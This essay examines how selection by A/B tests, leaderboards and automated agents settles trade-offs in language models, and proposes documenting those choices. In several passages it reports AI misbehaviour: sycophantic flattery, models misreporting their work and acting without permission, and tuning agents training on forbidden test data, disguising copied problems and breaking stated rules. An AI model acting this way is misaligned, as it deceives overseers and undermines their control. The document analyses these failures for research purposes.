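A single test of whether an update makes users return more often has little effect on flattery, but companies repeat these tests. Suppose each proposed update changes the return rate by a random amount drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and the developer keeps only the updates that raise it. The average gain per proposal is then 0.4 standard deviations. If the correlation between returning and flattery is 0.5, each proposal also adds 0.2 standard deviations of flattery on average, where one standard deviation is the typical effect of a single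 update. A hundred tests would add 20 standard deviations, about twice as far as a hundred unselected updates would typically drift in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the correlation lasts and that nobody measures flattery in the meantime. It also depends on how many tests a company runs. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, but these often combined many minor adjustments that the company had tested separately. OpenAI does not say how many of those tests involved users.

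Later events support both sides. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, which showed that a developer can reverse an accumulated drift. Some users complained that the new model was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so the measure that had favoured HH was still a company target after OpenAI had corrected the model's behaviour.

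A return rate can rise because ChatGPT is useful or because it flatters people, and the rate alone does not show which. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, and that is surely true of many visits. But the stakes can be high for a few people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths, although HH was available for only a few days and cannot account for most of them.

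### How OpenAI's release decisions changed

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give spot checks more weight, and treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. The most demanding promise was to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH.

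OpenAI made a very different decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

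Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent finishes more tasks but also has more chances to exceed its instructions.

In 2025 managers gave more weight to good user metrics than to experts' doubts, and in 2026 they gave more weight to poor alignment results than to gains in capability. The 2026 decision is evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch at OpenAI. It doesn't test the harder promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, whereas no test supported the doubts about HH. Circumstances had also changed, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week before the 2026 decision, after disclosing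 that agents had exceeded their instructions, and another incident would have been very damaging.

OpenAI has tended to build new tests after failures. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so the company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test the company built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

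A goal that is added to the selection process only after something goes wrong had no weight until then. Internal use before release reduces the harm done in discovering such a failure, because employees encounter it before the public does.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much sycophancy counts today. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have headings for deceptive interactions, obeying restrictions and mental health, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for it under another heading.

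### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by user preference. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In early 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

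Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but give inconsistent estimates of its size, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Their experiments on the real site are more informative. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

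They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Each was slightly better on some benchmarks, and both were strong finalists on Cohere's internal metrics. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons, and the two scores' margins of error overlap slightly.

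Singh and colleagues say that developers commonly end up with several final candidates that excel at different tasks but perform about equally well overall. A clear lead on a voting leaderboard can then decide which one the developer chooses, even if the lead is partly luck. In that case, the developer uses internal tests to eliminate the dominated candidates, and voters settle the trade-off among the rest.

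Voters don't know they have this influence. They compare two answers to one prompt and can't tell that a company is choosing between versions of its model. Their votes also provide little information about effects that take weeks to appear, such as dependence on a chatbot. The company decides which versions to enter, which one to publish, and what to ship. Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard need not match the one available to customers. When they differ, the votes determined the leaderboard entry but may not have affected the product.

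Votes can also shape a model through its training data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena rankings, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, so the votes were more useful to some developers than to others.

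"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on how many private versions a company can test, for example three at a time. These rules would reduce score inflation and unequal access to testing, but companies could still choose which version to release based on the votes of Chatbot Arena users.

### Agents that tune models against a score

AI agents now do some of this work. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one processor, and told them to raise the model's score. The agents chose the data, the training method and the checkpoint to submit. The 28 tasks paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks.

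In the published results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the developers' own tuned versions. But agents sometimes beat the developers on a single benchmark. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's tuned version scored 67%. As Rank and colleagues point out, Google was building a general assistant that also had to chat, reason and behave safely, while the agent had only one target. The agent's training is an extreme case of selection by one score, which gives every other quality of the model a weight of zero.

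The combined score used to rank the agents also contains a trade-off. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by

weight = 1 / (score of the developers' tuned models − score of the base models)

and then scale the weights to add up to 1. Benchmarks on which ordinary tuning gains little therefore count more. By this formula, BFCL gets the lowest weight, 7.5%, and AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, gets the highest, almost 23%. But agents' average scores ranged from 1.5% to 75.9% on BFCL and only from 0% to 5% on AIME. Across the 22 agent set-ups in the results, BFCL accounts for about 29% of the variation in the combined score and AIME for about 2%. The designers meant to favour hard problems, and the ranking depends mostly on easier ones.

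Other researchers have adopted this score. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports the same weighted aggregate for newer agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes further and generates tasks for training agents to do post-training. The choice of tasks then affects the agent and, through it, every model the agent later tunes.

Agents can also break unscored rules in pursuit of a higher score. PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions. In an audit of newer agents, an AI judge raised 23 flags for contaminated training data, 12 of them across 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer. In one case, it changed function names in copied test problems, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's API. After failing for several hours to train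 a good model, it generated data that way anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in its working memory by then.

The paper's remedy was to enforce the rule through the score by giving flagged runs the untrained model's result. This depends on the judge's accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that the judge may miss violations or flag innocent runs. Most agents showed awareness of the rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations.

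In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents search. Four agents worked on six benchmarks and could change the training data and a few settings, but not the training program. After each attempt they received a selection score, and at the end they submitted one checkpoint. A typical run produced four or five candidates and cost about $63 in training.

In 14 of the 24 runs, a later candidate beat the first. But 23 runs continued after reaching their best score, and of these, 18 ended with a worse candidate and five only matched the earlier one. This did little damage to the submitted models, because an agent can return to an earlier checkpoint. In the 12 runs on science questions, competition maths and command-line tasks, the agents always submitted a candidate with the highest selection score.

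The score that gets a checkpoint chosen is partly luck. When the chosen checkpoints were run again on the same tasks, their results differed from their selection scores by 3.9 points on average, some higher and some lower. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted a checkpoint that had scored 64% on science questions but scored 52% in the official evaluation, below the 61% scored by the model without any training. With only 100 questions, even the official figures are uncertain by about five points.

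OpenAI's process in 2025 had a stage where someone could object that the winner felt wrong. An agent that always submits the top score has no such stage unless its developer adds one. Agents can also make far more selections than people have time to review, which matters if small pressures accumulate. The experiments above involve small models or narrow tasks, but developers may soon delegate more of these choices to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its newest model in the second-highest band for AI self-improvement. If developers do delegate more, whoever writes an agent's target will settle most of the trade-offs in the models that agent tunes.

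### Whether benchmark authors choose the trade-off

Several groups affect which model people get, but few can stop a release. The table describes their usual roles, using the GPT-4o update as the main example.

| Party | What it decides | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Which tests exist and how the results combine | None |
| Annotators and leaderboard voters | Which of two answers is better, or how good one is | None |
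| Test users | Which version they like and return to | None |
| Engineers | The reward signals, the candidates and often the tests | They can withhold a candidate |
| Expert testers | Whether a candidate behaves as intended | Advice only, in April 2025 |
| Managers | Which results matter and whether to follow them | Full |
| AI agents | The training data and the checkpoint they submit | None, unless a developer releases their choice unchecked |

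Benchmark authors can greatly influence the trade-off, but they don't literally choose it, because they have no authority over releases. Developers pick the benchmark, can override its ranking and can set thresholds that a model must pass before launch.

The GPT-4o case fits this conclusion. Neither account mentions an outside benchmark author affecting the outcome. OpenAI decided which evaluations to run and left sycophancy out of them, and its managers decided that user metrics, including how many users returned, outweighed the Model Behavior team's doubts. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking how often people used ChatGPT was controversial when it began in early 2023.

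Benchmark designers come closest to choosing the trade-off when developers have the authority to set it but let it depend on what the benchmark contains. For example, NVIDIA took its reward weights from a search on RewardBench, so a different mix of answer pairs in that benchmark could have produced a different penalty for wordiness. Similarly, the agents in PostTrainBench had no goal except the target score.

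A company that overrides a ranking and ships the version that came second on a famous leaderboard may also lose publicity and customers. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI cancelled the model. The more closely a market follows one score, the more influence the people who produce it have over companies that are formally free to ignore it.

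Responsibility depends on knowledge as well as power. RewardBench's designers could hardly have foreseen how NVIDIA would use their pairs, though they are responsible for describing the benchmark accurately. People who clicked thumbs-up were reacting to one answer and had no reason to think about the default personality for 500 million others. OpenAI knew that its guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its experts had raised doubts. It accepts responsibility, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". By the same reasoning, a developer who gives an agent a target and releases the result is responsible for what the target left out.

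Some people think companies should not have this authority. Jackson agrees with the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it negligent to rely on a private company to make it, because each company gains from having the best model and a cautious one may lose to its rivals. Jackson wants governments to assess whether models are safe enough to release. Such a check could stop a dangerous model, but the company would still choose among the versions that passed. HH passed OpenAI's own safety evaluations, which focused on malicious users, so it would probably have passed an outside check with the same focus.

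In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also raised the possibility of gathering "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. An A/B test records which answer a person likes at that moment, but the same person might well take a different view if asked how much flattery a chatbot should offer everyone.

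## Selection rules that state the trade-off

OpenAI has promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. Under this rule, unlike with an average, a model cannot make up for a failed behaviour test with better maths. Developers have several other ways to choose between candidates without averaging all the goals. Each still requires a value judgement, but makes it easier to see what the judgement is and who makes it.

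| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum thresholds | One goal to maximise and a floor for each other goal | One model | Where to put the floors |
| Showing the Pareto front | Separate scores on every goal | All candidates that no other dominates | Which of them to pick |
| Preference vector | A weight for each validation metric | One model per set of weights | The weights |
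| Adjustable model | Several trained models, or one that takes weights from the prompt | A range of behaviour | The default and the limits |
| Asking affected people | Answers from a sample of people | Weights or principles | Whom to ask and how to combine their answers |

### Minimum thresholds

A developer can maximise one goal and require a minimum score on each of the others. Decision theorists call this the ε-constraint method:

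maximise f₁(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≥ εᵢ for every other goal i

In the earlier worked example, the most helpful of the five candidates scored 90 for helpfulness and 60 for refusing harm, and the least helpful scored 55 and 92. With a floor of 80 on refusal, candidates 3, 4 and 5 qualify, and candidate 3 wins because it is the most helpful. With a floor of 85, candidate 3 drops out and candidate 4 wins, which lowers helpfulness by 10 points and raises refusal by 6. Choosing the floor therefore decides the trade-off, as choosing the weights did when the scores were averaged.

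*A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) points out that the decision maker also chooses which goal to maximise. A floor of 85 on refusal selects candidate 4, while the same floor on helpfulness selects candidate 2 if the developer maximises refusal. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) warns that a floor can be too high for any candidate to meet. No candidate here refuses more than 92% of harmful requests, so a refusal floor of 95 would leave nothing to release. But the paper also notes that thresholds can find any point on the Pareto front, whatever its shape. Of three candidates scoring (90, 60), (74, 74) and (60, 90), no weighted average picks the middle one, but maximising the first goal with a floor of 70 on the second does.

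A floor on refusal implies an extreme exchange rate between refusal and helpfulness. No gain in helpfulness can make up for a refusal score below the floor, and extra points above it do not improve a candidate's ranking. With a floor of 80, a candidate with 95 for helpfulness and 79 for refusal would lose to candidate 3, with 80 and 82. This makes sense if the law requires a refusal score of 80, but not if someone picked 80 because it is a round number.

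Developers can build a threshold into training as well. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a method called Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping the average score from a model of harmfulness at or below a limit d. It trains on

helpfulness reward − μ × (harm score − d)

and adjusts μ as training proceeds, so that harm costs more when the model exceeds the limit. The developer chooses d, and training finds the weight μ that goes with it. A developer can therefore commit to an exchange rate between harm and helpfulness without ever seeing it.

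It is often unclear where the limit should come from. In one experiment, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a floor on helpfulness at 70% of the way from the starting model's average score to the best score among the candidate answers. The paper describes this as "not an externally calibrated welfare floor". The floor depends on the candidate answers, so with a poor set the same rule would accept a less helpful model.

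Measurement error matters most close to a floor. Suppose candidate 3 truly refuses 82% of harmful requests and the developer tests it on 400 prompts. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the measured rate falls below 80% about 15% of the time, and candidate 4 wins instead. A developer might require 95% confidence that the true rate is above the floor. A measured 82% would then pass only if the test had at least about 1,000 prompts, so a shorter test would favour the more cautious model.

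*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates safety margins from noisy human judgements during training and acts on the lower end of the plausible range. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a version of Safe RLHF that replaces the limit on average harm with a high-confidence guarantee. Both methods require someone to choose the level of confidence.

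### Deciding before, after or during the search

A floor and a weighted average both fix the preferences before anyone sees the results. Multi-objective decision theory studies when this is a good idea. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers et al., 2014) distinguishes three situations. If the weights are known at the start, an algorithm can combine the goals and return a single solution. If they will become known later, it should prepare a set that contains a suitable solution for any weights that might be chosen. In the third situation, called decision support, people never write the weights down and choose by looking at the solutions.

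People can also state preferences during the search. A developer might show managers three early candidates, learn that the managers would never accept a helpfulness score below 75, and train further candidates only to meet that minimum. This saves computation, but the managers' first reactions limit which candidates they see later.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue against the usual practice of writing one reward and adjusting it until the resulting behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this process examines only a few of the possible trade-offs, so it may miss a much better one. It also requires engineers to guess how weights will affect behaviour. Doubling the reward for a power station's output, for example, may not double the output. They say this guessing puts "decision power where it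 does not belong: with the engineers".

Their third objection is that a single reward does little to explain a decision. If a robot breaks a vase, a single reward might show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. Separate objectives could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then say whether the robot had misjudged the risk or valued the vase too little. Hayes and colleagues add that a sum of rewards cannot express every preference, such as a concern for fairness between people, and that preferences change.

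These arguments favour showing decision-makers the whole Pareto front. They would see how much helpfulness they would lose and how much refusal they would gain by moving from candidate 3 to candidate 4, and could discuss whether the change is worthwhile. But choosing after seeing the results also makes favouritism easier, a danger that a fixed score avoids.

The front depends on which models the developer trained. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) chose models for public-policy problems by both fairness and precision, the share of the cases a model selected that were correct. In a project on crowdfunding for education, choosing a model without disparities between groups meant losing nearly half the precision. The paper warns that other types of model, or other ways of reducing bias, might have made the trade-off much less drastic. Managers who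 see only the front may wrongly conclude that no better trade-off is possible.

A front also becomes less useful as the number of goals grows. If 200 candidates have independent scores on two goals, an average of about 6 are on the front. That average rises to about 67 with five goals and about 180 with ten. Real scores are usually correlated, which can make the front smaller, but a developer with fifty tests may still find that hardly any candidate dominates another.

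### A stated preference over several validation metrics

The method in *A Tale of Two Problems* tunes a data mixture to suit a stated preference vector. Instead of adding up the validation losses, it minimises the largest weighted loss:

minimise, over all models, the largest of λ₁f₁, λ₂f₂, …, λₛfₛ

Minimizing the largest weighted loss can reach parts of the Pareto front that a weighted sum misses. If the weighted losses end up equal, a metric with twice the weight of another has half its loss. For example, if the loss is each score's distance from 100 and the weights are equal, this rule selects the candidate with scores (74, 74), because its largest loss is 26 and the other two candidates each have a loss of 40.

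One experiment trained a small reward model on HelpSteer, an earlier version of the ratings behind NVIDIA's reward weights. Its three training sets contained the same answers, scored for coherence in the first, for verbosity in the second and with random numbers in the third. The method had to determine how much to rely on each set, and five validation metrics were used to judge the result. Varying the vector let the method cover an area at least 36% larger than any of three rival methods did. It took at most 70 seconds, while the fastest rival took over 500.

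The vector expresses a preference only loosely. Taken literally, weights of 0.96 and 0.01 mean that one loss should be 96 times smaller than another, which is rarely achievable and which few people would explicitly request. Milder vectors, with 0.84 on one metric and 0.04 on the others, did not improve performance when tested on a language model with a billion parameters. A developer who states a preference this way still has to examine the resulting model to learn what trade-off the weights produced.

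### Models that users can adjust

Developers can postpone the choice further by releasing a model whose balance between rewards can change after training. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of a model for each reward, then merged the copies in a weighted average, with λ setting each copy's share.

For news summaries, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. Averaging the models from two training runs gave a range of models, with trade-offs close to those from many separate runs at different reward weights. Measured by distance from an ideal result, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 and the separate runs 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the averaged models did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186.

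In the procedure that Rame and colleagues describe, the developer chooses λ last, trying many values and keeping the one with the highest "user's reward" on validation samples. This is again selection by a single score, although the score can now differ between users.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared two ways of reaching a new balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without training another model. One uses the model trained at the nearest weight, and the other averages the models trained at the weights on either side. Neither reliably matched a model trained directly at the desired weight. Averaging came closer overall, but fell well short on helpfulness when helpfulness had 90% of the weight. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

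Tsoi and Dönmez also asked which goals need an adjustable setting. In HelpSteer's human ratings, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both qualities at every weight. They argue that a setting to trade one for the other would offer users "a false choice". The more helpful answer was the less concise one in 77.4% of pairs, and no weight improved both. But the same check failed on a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, where goals that looked compatible seemed to conflict after training. Much of that conflict shrank when the researchers stopped the models from writing long, repetitive answers.

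The developer of a model that reads preference weights from the prompt has to decide which weights to train it on, and the model will probably serve rare preferences worse. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness. Their method therefore keeps shifting training towards the preferences the model currently serves worst, which is also a judgement about fairness between users.

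Even an adjustable model needs a default weighting, chosen by its developer, because many users will never state one. If one user in twenty changes the setting, the default determines the balance for the other 95%. If the developer picks that default by benchmark score, the benchmark's weights still settle the balance for most users. The developer also has to limit the weightings users can choose, since harmful answers can hurt other people. A prompt for Lee and colleagues' model might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", but someone planning an attack would ask for 100% helpful.

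### What a built-in weighting costs

The alternative is to train one weighting into the model for good. Gans proves that this can make the model worse for anyone who wants a different weighting, and calls the loss a "capability tax". The proof concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

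exp(reward / β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward.

The borderline question from the background section shows how large the loss can be. At equal weights, the full answer has a reward of 0.65 and the cautious answer has 0.55. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. After training with β = 0.02, it gives the full answer 99.3% of the time. For someone who puts 0.7 of the weight on safety, the full answer is worth 0.59 and the cautious one 0.69, so training lowers the average value to that person from 0.64 to 0.59.

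A system that drew several drafts from the starting model and picked the best by that person's weights would reach 0.69. Seven drafts from the starting model would include a cautious answer at least 99% of the time. The trained model would need about 690 drafts to have the same chance of including one, so choosing among its answers can hardly undo the training.

The theorem compares training with an ideal system that always finds the best available answer. It shows only that some loss exists when β is small enough and the two weightings favour different answers, and it does not measure the loss in real chatbots. Drawing extra drafts also uses computing power for every request, and the starting model may rarely produce a good answer to choose from.

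Gans also proves that training towards an objective never lowers performance if the objective is stable and the reward measures it correctly. Building preferences into a model can spare people a difficult choice. In an experiment Gans cites, radiologists who received accurate probabilities from an AI system often overrode them with worse judgements of their own. A simpler display, such as a few risk categories, might solve that problem without retraining. If a developer must build in a weighting, Gans suggests training less aggressively, with a larger β, to keep more alternatives available.

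### Asking people for the weights

Most people can choose between two chatbots, even though few can say whether safety should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.7. In the worked example, a person who prefers candidate 3 to both candidate 2 and candidate 4 implicitly gives helpfulness a weight between 0.375 and 0.571. These two comparisons narrow the weight enough to choose a candidate.

The best-known public exercise collected principles instead of weights. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour, then trained a model to follow the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model performed at least as well as one trained on the developer's own principles.

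The exercise settled fewer trade-offs than a set of weights would. People can vote for a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless without saying how much helpfulness they would give up for harmlessness. The researchers acknowledge that they could have connected abstract principles to results by showing participants examples of model behaviour, and could have let them deliberate instead of only submitting statements and voting. They also suggest asking people to judge particular cases, which would come closer to showing how much of one value they would give up for another.

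A survey of 1,000 people measures a percentage to within about three points, but only for the population it samples. The researchers expect that communities in other countries might choose different principles. A survey of a chatbot's users would leave out other people its harmful answers might affect, while a survey of the general public would include many who have never had a harmless request refused.

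Even a perfect sample doesn't determine how to combine the answers. Suppose 60% of people give helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and 40% give it 0.3. The first group likes candidate 2 best and the second likes candidate 4 best.

| Way of combining | Candidate chosen | Loss for the 60% | Loss for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 0 | 5.0 points |
| Average weight (0.54) | 3 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

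Each loss is the gap between the chosen candidate and the group's favourite, measured by the group's own weights. Averaging chooses a model that is nobody's favourite but that each group finds nearly as good as its own. Majority vote gives most people their favourite and leaves the minority much worse off. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a related criticism of the public exercise, describing it as a kind of majority rule. However, averaging lets people sway the result by exaggerating their weights. If the larger group claimed a weight of 1.0, the average would rise to 0.72 and candidate 2 would win.

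### Computing, noise and human attention

A developer can apply thresholds or Pareto reporting to existing candidate models without further training. Adjustable models need more training, but less than a separate model for every preference would. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, rewarded soups took 18.5 hours of processor time, less than a fifth of the time for eleven separate runs but about twice as long as their own method. Testing an adjustable model then takes more work than training it, because a developer should check it at many settings. Running fifty tests at each of eleven settings produces 550 results, and a safety failure may appear at only one setting.

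When errors in the scores are independent, they partly cancel out in an average, but with several floors a single unlucky result is enough to reject a model. A model that truly meets ten floors but has a 5% chance of failing each test by accident will fail at least one of them 40% of the time. On a Pareto front, noise mostly keeps inferior candidates from being eliminated, since a model needs only one lucky score to avoid being dominated.

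People's attention is probably the tightest limit. Weighing ten goals against each other requires nine exchange rates, and Hayes and colleagues mention a study of tank purchases with seventeen objectives. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) suggests a way to reduce the load. Drawing on research into human decisions, it argues that people often try to do as well as possible on their main goals and only want the others to be good enough. Its method applies thresholds for these other goals while the model is answering, because acceptable levels differ between users and tasks.

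Developers could use the same idea when choosing a release. With ten goals and 200 candidates, a developer might set floors on eight goals and show managers the front for the other two. If scores on those two are roughly independent, the managers would compare at most about six candidates instead of about 180.

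## Should these choices be documented?

A developer who sets minimum scores on eight goals has made eight value judgements before any manager compares the remaining candidates. Users of the finished model see none of them. The case for writing such judgements down runs as follows:

1. Selection settles trade-offs that affect users.
2. Users cannot see those trade-offs in the final scores.
3. People who settle trade-offs on behalf of others should be able to account for them.
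4. A written record would let others contest or correct the choice.

There is little to record when one candidate dominates the rest or the last few checkpoints differ only by noise, because selection then involves no real trade-off. Other choices do involve one, such as the choice between Plaut's versions of Phi 4, where the winner's helpfulness ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 depending on how the objectives were weighted.

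Readers can't tell from a model's final scores alone whether the company traded one goal for another, because the scores don't show what alternatives it had. Suppose a company reports 80 for helpfulness and 82 for refusing harmful requests. If its best alternative scored 78 and 80, the company gave up nothing. If the alternative scored 86 and 74, the company gave up 6 points of helpfulness to gain 8 points of refusal.

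Whether a record would change anything is less certain. Users got the April 2025 update to GPT-4o withdrawn within days without seeing any record, because the flattery was obvious in a single conversation. Many trade-offs are harder to notice. In Anthropic's tests on claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused about one more benign prompt in 100 than Opus 4.8 did. No single user could detect that difference, but it is large across millions of requests. A record would be most useful for trade-offs like this, but only if someone who reads it can put pressure on the developer.

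### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether experts make value judgements when they seem only to be weighing evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner reasoned that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

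Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The refusal rule in the background section has the same structure, because its threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to those who will act on them. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability is itself a decision that the evidence is good enough. Showing managers the Pareto front instead of a single chosen model is similar to what Jeffrey proposed. This works less well between a company and its users, because most users receive one default model and have nothing left to decide.

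In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to decisions made long before the final conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the unclear slides as tumours risks needless regulation, and not counting them risks people's health. A developer faces a similar decision when a chatbot's vague answer to a harmful request has to be scored as safe or unsafe. The two AI judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's study often disagreed about how to score such answers.

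Inductive risk concerns mistakes made under uncertainty, so it covers only part of model selection. Even with perfect measurements, a developer would have to make a value judgement to choose between a more helpful candidate and a more cautious one. The case for documentation therefore doesn't depend on Rudner being right. Rudner and Douglas add that the measurements may also contain value judgements, so a record of the weights alone would be incomplete.

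Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, make a related argument about how researchers compare families of models. Deep learning became dominant after a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. According to Dotan and Milli, researchers then increasingly compared models in settings with abundant data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Which kind of model wins can depend on how much data the test provides. They argue that tests with abundant data and computing power favour the centralisation of power and work against privacy and environmental sustainability.

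Dotan and Milli warn that people accept hidden values "as a default", and that they must recognise values before they can choose them intentionally. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues that accuracy and efficiency look purely technical but become political once researchers rank them above other values and decide how to measure them. These arguments support making the trade-off visible to the people who choose, but they don't show that everyone else must see it too, which depends on the drawbacks of disclosure.

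### A sample record

An example makes the drawbacks of documentation easier to judge. The record below covers the five candidates from the earlier example, at equal weights. The last row and the origin of the weights are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Candidates (helpfulness, refusal of harm) | 1 (90, 60); 2 (86, 74); 3 (80, 82); 4 (70, 88); 5 (55, 92) |
| Selection score | 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.5 × refusal |
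| Origin of the weights | Default setting of the evaluation software, kept after review |
| Implied exchange rate | One point of helpfulness for one point of refusal |
| Chosen | Candidate 3 (81.0) |
| Runner-up | Candidate 2 (80.0) |
| Given up | 6 points of helpfulness, in return for 8 of refusal |
| Other weights with the same result | 0.375 to 0.571 on helpfulness |
| Uncertainty | With an error of 1.48 points per selection score, candidate 2 would beat candidate 3 in about 32% of repeats |
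| Goals not measured | Sycophancy, honesty, length of answers |
| Approved by | Head of model behaviour, who followed the ranking |

Someone who thinks the released model refuses too much could use this record to show that the runner-up was more helpful, and that its score was so close that the ranking hardly justifies the choice. The head of model behaviour would have to give some other reason for preferring candidate 3, such as a view that helping with harm is worse than a needless refusal, and the choice would at least no longer rest on a default setting.

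The entry for unmeasured goals could matter even more. If a manager at OpenAI had been required in April 2025 to list the guidelines that had no matching test, the list would have included the guideline against sycophancy.

### Objections and replies

Developers have commercial reasons to keep details of their training secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercial sensitivity as one reason for not publishing some information about training and computing power. The sample record reveals neither the training data nor the method, and a developer could publish only the differences between candidates. NVIDIA went further with HelpSteer2 and published its reward weights, but it had less to lose because it mainly sells chips and gave the models away. Even bare scores can show a rival what is achievable, so commercial sensitivity is some reason not to publish a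 record, but almost no reason not to keep one inside the company.

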